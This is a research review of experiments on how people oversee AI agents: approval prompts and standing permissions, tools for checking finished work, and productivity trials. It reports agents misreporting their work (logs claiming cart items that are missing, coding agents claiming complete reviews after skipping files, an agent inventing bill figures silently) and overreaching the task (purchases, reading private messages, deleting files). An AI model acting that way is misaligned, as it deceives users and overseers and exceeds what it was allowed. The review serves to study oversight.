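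People with standing rules blocked the least overreach, 39.6 percent, compared with 59.6 percent for people who approved each action and 53.9 percent for those with automated review. After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, the gap was 20.1 percentage points compared with approval of each action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points compared with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the gap with approval of each action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most required actions through.

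The rules settled few decisions in advance. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for every category. As a result, 199 of the 245 overreach actions in this group came back to the user as approval prompts.

Users then approved 133 of those 199 actions, and "allow" rules let through another 15, for a total of 148 allowed. The "never" rules blocked 31. The protection was therefore weak mostly because of users' decisions during the task, not because of permissions they had granted earlier and forgotten.

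The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when a prompt asked them about it:

| Overreach action | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
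| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The percentages for standing rules leave out people whose "never" or "allow" rules had already settled the decision, and those who remained may have been more willing to approve. That can't explain the whole difference, because across all 35 people in the standing-rules group, 4.2 overreaching actions ran per person, compared with 2.8 for approval of each action and 3.2 for automated review.

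Some of this overreach may have been welcome, because Yan defined overreach by the assigned task, not by what each person wanted. For example, almost everyone was happy for the agent to call the airport, although the task did not require it. But people with an "ask" rule also approved actions they had earlier rejected. In 56 cases, they faced an overreach action that they had said beforehand the agent should never take, and they approved it in 24.

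The experiment doesn't show why people with standing rules approved more. Perhaps choosing "ask" made them feel protected, so they took each prompt less seriously. Every group reported a strong sense of control, so that feeling is poor evidence that a permission system protects its users.

Standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. Setting up the rules took about half a minute, so the total time fell only from 142 to 129 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. On a second day, people could reuse their rules and would probably save more time, but they wouldn't necessarily block more overreach.

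Yan's participants didn't risk their own money or data, and the agent followed a fixed script however they answered. The three designs differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of writing rules from the effect of when prompts appeared or which actions they covered. The app was simulated, with no live websites to inspect. Late in recruitment, Yan assigned new participants only to the standing-rule group, but the gaps were slightly larger among people recruited earlier.

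Automated review probably looked better here than it would in an ordinary product. The reviewer referred every overreach action to the user, while the reviewers in the OSGuard tests often failed to recognise unsafe actions. Standing rules also had an artificial advantage, because researchers had checked the category of every action. In a separate test, a model that sorted software tools into categories failed to stop 14 percent of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

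### Narrower permissions

The broad categories may be one reason people chose "ask" so often. "Never spend money" would stop the agent from booking the ride to the airport, while "allow" would let it buy a lounge pass. But breadth can't be the only reason. Every action in the private-information category was overreach, so "never" would have had no downside for users, yet 23 of the 35 chose "ask" because they didn't know in advance which actions would come up.

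In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) let users grant agents narrower permissions. Their system, ConLeash, describes each request by where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the action does. If an agent tries to search for a price list, the user can allow searches within the sales folder but not the rest of the computer. Later searches prompt the user again only if they go outside that folder.

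Sixteen people tried ConLeash, which let them limit lasting permissions, and an ordinary system whose lasting permissions covered a whole tool. They granted lasting permissions 3.5 times as often with ConLeash. Fifteen preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. All 16 trusted it more than a language model that gives consent on the user's behalf.

This fits the idea that people are more willing to make a decision in advance when they can see its limits. The clerk might refuse to let an agent send emails without restriction but allow it to request quotes from three named suppliers. However, the figures on choices and preferences don't show how much overreach people stopped.

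Li and colleagues tested the software separately on 984 recorded sequences of agent actions. It let 98.3 percent of harmless actions through and caught 99.4 percent of actions that went beyond an earlier permission. In 50 sessions from real use, it detected 278 of 291 such actions. These are strong results, but the developers were testing their own system on tools with structured requests, which are easier to check than a web agent's clicks.

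### Does frequent approval make people careless?

Designers often worry about approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they start approving them without reading them. Li and colleagues give it as a reason for ConLeash, and Yan suggests that it could develop under "ask" rules. The experiments provide less direct evidence of it than one might expect.

In Yan's experiment, the people who saw the most prompts approved the smallest share of overreach, 40 percent, compared with 46 percent under automated review and 67 percent of the overreach that standing rules sent to users. This suggests that the number of prompts was not the main cause of careless approval. But people spent less than two and a half minutes on all 18 prompts combined, and an employee who approves an agent's actions every day for months might behave differently.

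People spent about 8 seconds per prompt when they approved every action and 12 seconds under automated review. The shorter time could be an early sign of haste, or routine actions may simply be quicker to judge. Seven of the ten prompts under automated review concerned overreach, compared with seven of the 18 when people approved everything.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examines how people's checking changes as they use agents repeatedly, which is closer to the clerk's situation. In its preliminary study, people said they checked less, especially when programming, and often relied on whether the result visibly worked. A failure could "snap" them back into checking. The main study used repeated tasks to test whether that attention lasted after the failure, and recorded where people looked and what they did. A similar experiment on approval prompts would need the agent to overreach occasionally,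 so that researchers could count how often people approved the overreach in the first week and in the tenth.

Participants in the Magentic-UI study disliked some prompts more than others. Six saw no need to approve adding an item to a cart, and three found it excessive to have to approve a plan change they had requested. But four endorsed approval before payments, and two wanted more prompts than were strictly necessary. Four also asked for a third option, besides accepting or refusing, to tell the agent what to do instead. Five wanted the agent to ask them more often about details missing from a request, such as their budget before it recommended a restaurant.

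## Experiments on checking finished work

A person who lets an agent run in the background can judge its work only from its answer, its trace and any records it changed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of how well people find errors this way. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of AI agents.

The first study used the hour-long Magentic-UI sessions described earlier, but counted how often the participant and the agent together got the task right. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems, they got the wrong result on 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations.

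Only one recipe list was fully correct, although the researchers accepted four others as reasonable. For most of the wrong lists, the agent had not scrolled down to the appetiser section, even though its heading was on the screen. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none found the right answer.

### An error inside the trace

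In the one pizza order that went wrong, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the participant read the log and believed it, but the cart held only two.

This participant did check, but used a log that contained the mistake, so reading it more carefully wouldn't have helped. The participant could have opened the cart instead, which would have taken a few seconds.

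An agent's log can be wrong because the agent writes it and can be mistaken about what happened. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted faults in agents' tools. The agents flagged an explicit error in 91 percent of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59 percent. In another experiment the paper cites, coding agents skipped files they should have reviewed in 68 percent of runs. In most of those runs, they claimed a complete review or did not mention the skipped files.

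Software can catch some of these false reports by inspecting the end state, such as the contents of the cart. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) compared 144 matched pairs of runs with and without such a check, and found that agents made fewer wrong claims about the outcome when the check was used. It did not help a GPT model, apparently because that model was already more cautious in its reports. This kind of error may therefore become rarer as models improve.

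### Three ways to summarise a run

Nine of the 12 participants complained that Magentic-UI's plans, explanations and screenshots were long or repetitive. The researchers therefore designed three shorter summaries and tested them with 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes, joined in the order they happened.
- The citation design explained the answer in a short text. Clicking an underlined phrase opened the screenshot that supported it.
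- The specification listed requirements that the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. Below them it listed assumptions, meaning choices the agent had made that affected the answer, such as pricing a museum membership without guests.

The researchers wrote the summaries by hand and followed the trace even where it was wrong. For example, if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the specification showed a tick. Each participant judged nine finished tasks, three with each design, and two of every three answers were wrong.

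| Design | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification looks best, but each design came with its own tasks, so its tasks may have been easier to judge. The marking was also uneven, because the researchers let participants reply that they had too little information for both wrong answers in the citation design, but for only one of the two in each of the other designs. The ranking was a reasonable basis for choosing what to develop next, but it doesn't establish that one design works better.

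Participants spent about as long checking a task as they estimated they would need to do it themselves, which was between seven and eight minutes on average. Thinking aloud slowed them down, and people paid to check in a laboratory probably also check more than they would at their desks.

### How a reasonable process hides a wrong result

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often justified it by citing the agent's process. Six of the 12 gave reasons of this kind, and one wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

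A sensible procedure can produce a wrong result. Opening three suppliers' sites, comparing the prices and choosing the lowest is a good way to buy chairs, but the agent might copy the price of a model without armrests. A flowchart of that run would show the same steps as a flowchart of a correct one.

A summary of the agent's process can reveal a missing step. In one task, the agent had to find hikes recommended by people with children, and a participant rejected its answer because it had never checked whether the reviewers had children. But users have to think of the missing step themselves to spot it. Pages the agent never opened and better sources it never found are even harder to notice, because a record of its actions doesn't include them.

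Supporting evidence can mislead in a similar way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the summary had evidence for every criterion they could think of. Others opened one screenshot and overlooked the rest.

People also used the agent's process to find errors, so hiding it didn't solve the problem. Participants complained that the specification lacked context, and they went back to the full trace eight times when using it, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation design. Eight participants ranked the displays by how well they supported checking, and on average they put the full Magentic-UI trace first, although the 12 participants as a group liked it least.

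### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

The final interface combined the specification with the full trace. A green tick meant a requirement was met, a yellow question mark meant its status was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it. Users could click a requirement or an assumption to see the relevant passage and screenshot, with the important part highlighted. They could also open the website.

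Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use a browser freely and had about five minutes per answer.

The researchers reported the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations (how widely scores are spread). For example, when people missed an error, they rated their confidence at 3.64 out of 7 on average with the ordinary trace and 4.82 with the new interface. Dividing the difference of 1.18 points by the standard deviation of about 1.35 gives 0.88. A correction for small samples, which tend to exaggerate effects, reduces this to 0.85. By the cut-offs the researchers used, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A minus sign means the figure was lower with the new interface.

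| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The small rise in accuracy is even less encouraging because the new interface didn't help people find more errors. The published averages imply that they found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trace and the same number with the new interface. The gain came entirely from right answers, two of which people had rejected with the ordinary trace.

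With the new interface, people were also more confident when they wrongly accepted an answer (4.82) than when they rightly rejected one (4.23). A clerk who rechecked only the orders she felt unsure about would tend to recheck those she had rightly rejected and skip those she had wrongly accepted. The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence, since some repeated the agent's mistakes.

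These estimates are very uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the study doesn't rule out an effect in either direction. The interval for time includes zero, and the one for confidence barely excludes it. The calculation also treats the 22 missed errors as independent judgements, although they came from the same 12 people.

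Small studies are better for showing that a problem exists than for measuring how common it is. If one person believes a false log, that shows it can happen, and if nine people complain about long traces, the length is probably a real problem. But a study of twelve people is too small to estimate how often users miss errors at work, or to choose between two designs with similar results.

### Checking on live pages

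Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, let people work with the pages an agent visited instead of a summary of what it saw. They first examined 96 recorded runs of web agents. The average run had 12.3 steps and visited 5.2 pages, but only 3.1 steps and 2.2 pages mattered for tracing how the agent reached its answer. The rest included home pages, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

HANSEL uses a language model to pick out the pages that the agent's answer relied on. It then repeats the agent's actions to restore each page with the same search terms, filters and scroll position, and highlights the evidence in red. The page is live, so the user can correct a mistake there. In one run, the agent was looking for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched in Highland Park. A user who noticed could type in Detroit and keep the student filter and the price sorting.

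The selection included 86 percent of the pages that human annotators considered relevant, and 80 percent of the selected pages were relevant. About one highlight in six was invalid, sometimes because the model had treated its own reasoning as text on the page.

Fourteen people, most without experience of web agents, then checked eight answers each. They used HANSEL for four and an ordinary display with source links for the other four, and had the full trace in both cases. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had to correct the errors as well as notice them.

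Participants who submitted a correct answer took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with the ordinary display, and they rated their effort at 2.89 and 4.39 out of 7, respectively. Much of the saving came from not having to repeat the agent's searches. People completed half of their successful checks without opening another browser when they used HANSEL, compared with 2 of 42 when they used source links.

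With HANSEL, accuracy rose from 75.0 to 82.1 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the agent was wrong, people submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. Their confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7.

As in the test of Magentic-UI's new interface, a better display made people faster and more confident but didn't clearly improve their accuracy. The results agree closely, but HANSEL provides stronger evidence on speed because its time saving was statistically significant. Its evidence on misplaced confidence is weaker because Zhang and colleagues didn't report confidence separately for missed errors. They note that accuracy did not fall, but they also saw some participants confirm that the agent had taken the expected actions and then accept the answer without checking whether those actions were right.

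The two designs would also catch different errors. HANSEL could have exposed the missing pizza item by displaying the cart, while a specification based on the log would have marked the item as complete. But HANSEL shows only pages that the agent visited. If the agent never opened the page with the delivery charges, HANSEL won't show them to the clerk, whereas a list of assumptions might include "delivery is free". HANSEL does make it obvious when an answer has no page to support it, as in a recorded run where an agent named a wheelchair-accessible bar near a Philadelphia museum from memory.

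### Silent and obvious defects

*Looks Fine to Me* studied checking in more detail, but with programmers. Thirty-six people who knew basic Python each used an AI agent for six short programming tasks. The agent wrote correct code for two tasks. In two others, an obvious defect made an automated check fail, with a comment that explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect but passed the check. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

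*Looks Fine to Me* separates three things that people often call oversight:

- Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked, based on their own ratings.
- Behavioural oversight is what they do to check, such as reading the code, running it or questioning the agent.
- Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

People fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so they usually thought their oversight was effective even when it had failed.

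People did more than run the automated check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but they examined a risk connected with the task's requirements in only 40. They produced evidence of the defect in 35, recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed the defect in two other tasks by different routes.

One task shows why a test's relevance matters. The agent's code added up members' charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

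People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indicator than their confidence of whether they had fixed the silent defect. The thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 when people fixed it and 3.49 when they missed it. People also spent nearly twice as long on the tasks in which they found the defect (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), but some of that time may have gone into fixing it.

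After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. In the second half, participants fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36 in the first half. Their checks were better targeted but no more frequent, and their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

An obvious failure may also have made people briefly more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this finding is tentative and needs a larger test.

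### From code to web tasks

Kaufman and Murali (2026) also found a gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, they asked 86 programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are statements about what a piece of code should do. The programmers accurately judged 74 percent of the correct assertions and 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and were similarly confident about both. Plain-language explanations did not help overall.

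The pattern probably applies to web tasks too, because participants in the studies of Magentic-UI often checked the arithmetic or compared the text with a screenshot, then missed an error elsewhere. Like a passed automated check, a "Saved" message is real evidence of success but may not cover the requirement that went wrong. For the chair order, the equivalent of the refund test would be comparing the agent's total with the supplier's total including delivery.

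The rates may not apply to web tasks, since they varied widely even within the programming experiment. People fixed one silent defect in 9 of 12 attempts and another in 1 of 12. Beginners fixed 17 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, so a clerk who knows her suppliers may do much better than a new one. A clerk can also compare a price with the supplier's page without understanding how the agent works.

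But a programmer can run code repeatedly with invented charges, while a clerk can't submit a test order to see what arrives. Four of the six programs were also defective, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than a user who has seen 30 correct orders. These differences make the experiment poor evidence of how often a clerk's checks will fail, though it is still good evidence of how checks fail.

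### When the standard changes during the task

HANSEL, the programming experiment and the test of the new Magentic-UI interface all used tasks that researchers could mark as right or wrong. In the first Magentic-UI sessions, some participants changed their requirements during the task. One received five of six tuna recipes, noticed that one was missing and decided that five were "probably good enough". Five participants added items to their food order after seeing the options, and some changed their goal in other ways, such as asking for a different output format.

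Adding garlic puffs after seeing the menu is sensible, but a user who accepts five recipes may be lowering their standard to avoid running the agent again. The user appears satisfied in both cases. The researchers adjusted their marking when participants changed the task, and they accepted default choices unless a participant had specified otherwise, so strict marking doesn't explain the high error counts.

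Participants did not always share a single standard. The aquarium's ticket prices varied by day, and the three who noticed each wanted a different calculation, based on the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only.

The agent also made choices that nobody had discussed. It assumed that the family lived in Washington State when calculating prices for a children's museum, which listed all its prices on one page, but assumed that they lived elsewhere for the aquarium, where residents had to tick a box. The inconsistency apparently came from the layout of the websites. Only two participants noticed the aquarium assumption, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they were watching at the right moment, and neither obtained the resident price.

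Participants in the later test wanted to edit the requirements and assumptions and have the agent act on the changes. An editable list seems more useful than one they can only read. If the clerk writes down "total including delivery, by the end of the month" before she sees any offers, she can still change her mind, but she will know that she has done so. Users would still need such a list with a more capable agent, because it could calculate the aquarium savings correctly but use weekend prices for a family that only goes on Tuesdays.

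## Experiments on the speed and quality of work

Studies of checking show how often people catch an agent's errors, but not whether people who delegate tasks work faster or better than people who don't. The most direct test would be a randomised trial, in which a company gives a web agent to randomly chosen employees and compares their work with that of colleagues without one.

Nobody appears to have published such a trial for web agents in offices. Bojinov (2026) registered a related experiment, *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, planned for February 2026 at a large company. It was to include about 2,000 of some 7,000 employees and compare agents built with local knowledge, a centrally developed agent and Microsoft's standard Copilot. Its main measure is work quality, followed by time and how much people delegate. No results seem to be public yet.

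Existing experiments compare agents with paid workers, or people who have AI with people who don't. They are the closest evidence on delegating web tasks, though most of the work in them had little to do with operating websites.

### Agents and freelancers on the same tasks

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 freelancers with four agent set-ups on 16 tasks. The tasks, such as checking attendance records and designing a logo, covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Three freelancers with relevant experience did each task, using any software they liked. The agents were ChatGPT agent, Manus and two versions of the open-source OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4. A program scored each attempt at several checkpoints.

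The agents were much faster and cheaper than the freelancers but less accurate. On tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3 percent less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the two OpenHands agents cost $0.94 and $2.39. But the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower than the freelancers'.

The scores may understate the freelancers' advantage, because they often did useful work that nobody had asked for. Two-thirds of those who designed a company's web page made it work on phones and tablets, while every agent made a page for laptops only. But all four agent set-ups date from 2025, so the gap in accuracy has probably narrowed.

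### Programs instead of clicks

Agents and freelancers went through mostly the same stages but used different tools. To make a presentation from a set of figures, a person might use Excel and then PowerPoint. The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even slides and logos, and even when their developers had trained them to operate a screen. Their program-use rate across the tasks was 93.8 percent.

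This habit explains some of their speed, since a program can clean 10,000 rows of data far faster than a person can edit them. It also limits how far the result applies to web agents. If a purchasing system offers only a form, the agent has to click through it and could save much less time.

Working through programs also changes when people can check their work. Someone who builds a table on the screen sees each figure as she enters it, but a program produces the whole table at once. Wang, Shao and colleagues found that people checked their work along the way more often when they used programs. Someone who receives a finished table from an agent has had no chance to notice mistakes while it was being built.

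### Invented figures and substituted files

In one task, an agent had to copy data from images of bills into a spreadsheet. People found this trivial, but the agent couldn't read the images. It made up plausible numbers, put them in the spreadsheet and didn't mention the problem, even in its recorded reasoning.

In another case, a user supplied companies' annual reports as PDF files. The agent had trouble extracting the numbers, so it searched the web for annual reports and used those instead. The originals were public, so the substitution might have done no harm. If a supplier had sent the clerk a private quote with a negotiated discount, an agent that searched the web instead would probably have found only the list price.

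Both agents delivered work that looked finished. Wang, Shao and colleagues suggest that training may encourage this if it rewards an agent's output without checking how the agent produced it. They give examples of fabrication but no rate, so we can't tell how common it was.

The researchers turned the agents' actions into readable summaries, but such a trace may not reveal the problem. For the bills, the summary described a program that extracted data from five receipts the agent had just viewed, but the program contained five invented entries. A clerk would have to compare at least one entry with its receipt to notice.

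### Newer comparisons

Two comparisons from 2026 also included human workers. One, *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), is a benchmark of long tasks in office software. All the models tested were substantially cheaper and faster than people, but none came close to the quality of people's work.

The gap between agents and humans was smaller in *Buildrix* (2026), which tested agents on building engineering tasks such as modelling a heat pump or predicting how many people would occupy a building the next day. Agents matched or beat the engineer on three of eight tasks and scored close to the engineers overall. The comparison used only one engineer's score per task, so a different engineer could have changed the count of three. An average agent run took 9.3 minutes and cost $0.58.

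More expensive models didn't always get better results. Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded in 88 percent of its runs at an average cost of $0.23 per run, while Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 78 percent at $1.31. With about 24 runs per model, the difference in success rates could easily be due to chance, but there is no reason here to assume that the more expensive model needs less checking.

The two benchmarks differ on how close agents come to human quality, perhaps because they cover different work. Engineers can express many calculations as programs, which suits the way agents work. Office documents also have to look right and meet a client's expectations, and agents in the 2025 comparison often neglected formatting.

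### Running time and total time

Agents look very fast in all these comparisons, partly because the comparisons count the time an agent runs but leave out specifying the task and checking and repairing the work, which are also part of the cost test. In the *Buildrix* comparison, for example, someone had to write the structured requests that the agents received.

An agent may work much faster than a person and still deliver finished work only slightly sooner. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a task takes a person an hour by hand and an agent 7 minutes. If she spends 5 minutes describing the task and 10 checking the result, the total is 22 minutes. If half the results are wrong and she redoes those by hand, the average rises to 52 minutes, even if she catches every error. The agent takes 88 percent less time than she does, but she has the finished work only 13 percent sooner.

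She can work on something else while the agent runs, so the task takes only 45 minutes of her time. A company therefore needs to know both how long an order takes to complete and how many minutes of an employee's attention it uses. Commercial comparisons may report neither. *Tendem* (2026) presents a service that combines AI agents with human workers and compares it with agents and freelancers on quality, execution time and price. None of these directly measures how long a client spends writing the brief or checking the result.

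The freelancers used AI in about a quarter of their recorded work. Those who used it for a single step, such as finding ideas for a logo, worked 24.3 percent faster than those who didn't use it. Those who relied on it for the whole task worked 17.7 percent slower and spent more of their time reviewing and debugging.

The slowdown is weak evidence because the published percentages imply that only about three of the 48 freelancers automated a whole task. Those freelancers chose to automate, and Wang, Shao and colleagues suspect that they knew less about the task than the others, so they might have been slow without AI too.

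A better-known randomised trial by Becker, Rush, Barnes and Rein, cited in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source programmers by 19 percent, even though the programmers thought they had worked about 20 percent faster.

That trial tested tools from early 2025, and other studies have found gains. Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, cites field experiments in which programmers' productivity rose by more than 10 percent. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* points out that results also depend on the setting, the tool and the experiment's design. The 19 percent figure is now mainly of historical interest, but the mismatch between felt and measured speed is still a reason not to rely on users' estimates of their own speed.

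In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), agents improved productivity but harmed people's understanding of their code. Participants took a quiz on what they already knew, then built websites, either letting an agent write the code or mostly writing it themselves. Afterwards, they answered questions about their code and extended it. Weaker understanding may slow people down later when they have to change what the agent built.

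### Dividing the work by step

If using AI for single steps works better than handing over everything, a person and an agent could share a task. Wang, Shao and colleagues propose dividing it according to how easily a program can do each step:

- Agents should do steps that a program can do reliably, such as cleaning a spreadsheet.
- Steps such as designing a logo are possible with a program but awkward. It isn't clear yet whether agents should get better programming tools for them or learn to work on the screen as people do.
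- People should do steps that depend heavily on seeing, such as reading poorly scanned bills.

The AI agent Manus had failed a data analysis task after getting stuck looking for the right files. When a person found the files first, the agent completed the analysis correctly, 68.7 percent faster than a person working alone.

One difficult step can make a long task fail, so this kind of help can be very effective. Alenezi gives the simplest formula for the chance of completing a task. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. With 20 steps and a 95 percent chance of success at each, the agent would complete only about 36 percent of tasks. The formula is only a rough guide, because real agents can correct some mistakes and one mistake can cause others.

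If an agent succeeds 99 percent of the time on each of the first 19 steps of a 20-step task, but only half the time on the last, it would complete about 41 percent of such tasks alone. If a person did the last step without error, the completion rate would double to about 83 percent.

But she has to know which step to do herself. The researchers knew where Manus needed help because they had already watched it fail. A clerk with a new task doesn't know where the agent will need help, and it may continue past the difficult step without any sign of trouble, as the invented bill entries show.

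Showing an agent how people work also helped with some steps but not others. When the researchers gave an agent a description of how people had processed the bills, opening them one by one and then combining the data, it got the right result. A similar description didn't help Manus find its files, probably because it could already work out the steps but couldn't carry them out.

Dividing work by how easily a program can do it also ignores the consequences of a mistake. Submitting an order form is easy to automate, but it is the step the clerk most needs to control. For the chair order, the agent could collect prices and calculate totals, while the clerk checks that the chairs in the pictures are the right ones and submits the order.

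### AI and tasks with several actions

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) ran a randomised experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Participants did professional tasks either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Some tasks were mainly analysis or writing, such as interpreting a statistical test. Others required several external actions, such as making a project timetable in a spreadsheet and emailing it.

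Experienced professionals graded the work on a seven-point scale. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and $30 for a grade of 5 or more, so total earnings per minute reflected both speed and quality. The table shows how much AI raised each measure on average. The last column gives the probability of a gap between the two kinds of task at least as large as the one observed if AI helped equally with both.

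| Measure | Analysis and writing | Several external actions | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | +0.82 points | +0.27 points | 11% |
| Earnings per minute, without bonuses | +$0.83 | +$0.18 | 5.0% |
| Total earnings per minute | +$1.58 | +$0.34 | 4.3% |

The gains on analysis and writing were clear. None of the gains on tasks with several actions was statistically significant, so the true effect on those tasks could be zero or much larger than estimated.

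The difference in grades was not significant either, so the experiment doesn't establish that AI improves quality more on analytical tasks than on the others. The evidence for a difference in earnings is slightly stronger, but both results are borderline, and neither would be significant after a strict correction for comparing three measures.

The bonus also makes total earnings sensitive to small changes in quality. Someone who takes 25 minutes and gets a grade of 4 earns $0.60 a minute. If AI helps her finish in 20 minutes with a grade of 5, she earns $1.50 a minute, which is 150 percent more. An employer without such a bonus wouldn't gain as much.

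The smaller gains on tasks with several actions matter for web agents, because web tasks such as ordering chairs also involve several actions. But the participants used text-only chatbots with limited access to tools, so Merali warns that the results may underestimate what AI can do. A chatbot could tell a participant how to lay out a timetable, but she still had to open the spreadsheet, enter the dates and send the email.

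A web agent could therefore close the gap by taking over those actions, but it could also make mistakes in them that a chatbot has no chance to make. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger. Its small gains are a reason to test web agents on such tasks, but they don't measure how well web agents would perform.

On the experiment's analytical tasks, people who revised AI's work improved the weak models' answers but made the strong models' answers worse. The strongest models working alone received grades of about 5 to 6. People who used them averaged about 4.3, much the same as people who used weak models.

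Merali suggests that people aim for a fixed standard and then stop. That explanation doesn't fit the pay incentive very well, because their average grade of 4.3 was below the one that would have doubled their earnings. Perhaps they couldn't recognise the better answer, or asked the model for help with only part of the task. Either way, a person's involvement doesn't automatically improve the result, so a company that requires staff to revise an agent's work should check whether their revisions help.

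### More finished work, less understanding

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company GitHub Copilot, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, as an agent that could do a whole task. The professionals had 30 minutes for a data-science assessment that the company had used in hiring, when applicants had several days and no AI.

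Participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. They were told that the data didn't record who had left, so they needed a reasonable substitute. An agent could cause what data scientists call label leakage by counting anyone whose meeting hours fell sharply as having left, then letting the model use meeting hours to predict who leaves. The model would be right more than 90 percent of the time, but only because it had learned the agent's own rule.

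Of the 15 people who built a model, 11 submitted one with label leakage without noticing, including four of the six experts and seven of the nine novices. The high accuracy looked like success, as a "Saved" message does on a website.

People who delegated more finished more of the assessment but understood less of it. Nine people pasted the whole brief into the agent, and their work was 82 percent complete on average. Five explored the data and divided up the problem first, and theirs was 18 percent complete. One designer sent only two prompts and submitted complete work but couldn't explain how the model worked, while a data scientist who answered every question about the model correctly had finished an eighth of the assessment.

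Ma and colleagues also report that people who delegated more were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Validity averaged 51 percent for those who pasted the brief and 65 percent for those who explored first. It averaged 62 percent for people with high understanding and 51 percent for those with low understanding, but that difference was not statistically significant. People who never built a model weren't scored on avoiding label leakage, so the scores don't cover the same work for everyone.

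Experts tended to check more than novices did, and fewer of them finished. Only two of the eight experts produced a complete working analysis with example results, compared with six of the 12 novices. The time limit probably exaggerated this gap, because an expert with several days could have explored the data and still finished. But expertise didn't guarantee careful work. One expert handed everything to several agents and ran out of time before he could review the result.

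People who trusted AI more were more confident in their work, but their work was no better. Participants also had trouble checking analyses without an agent. In a separate exercise, 70 percent noticed that an analysis had wrongly excluded some employees, but nobody noticed that its text described a negative relationship where the figures showed almost none. To find that error, they would have had to compare a claim with the number behind it, as the clerk must do with a table of prices.

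The study tested 20 people from one company on a single task, so it is better for suggesting explanations than for measuring effects. The main warning for employers is that counting finished reports makes the person who pasted the brief look most productive, while the leakage harms whoever later relies on the model.

### A field trial with supervised agents

The closest study to a randomised trial of web agents in an office took place at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in August 2024. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 647 remote customer-service workers who were paid per chat. For 302 of them, an AI agent handled standard enquiries while they supervised it and dealt with other customers themselves. The other 345 handled every chat without the agent.

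Standard enquiries took 16.8 percent less time with the agent. The agent seems to have solved problems about as often as people did, since customers were no more likely to come back about the same problem within a week. However, customers rated the service 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale.

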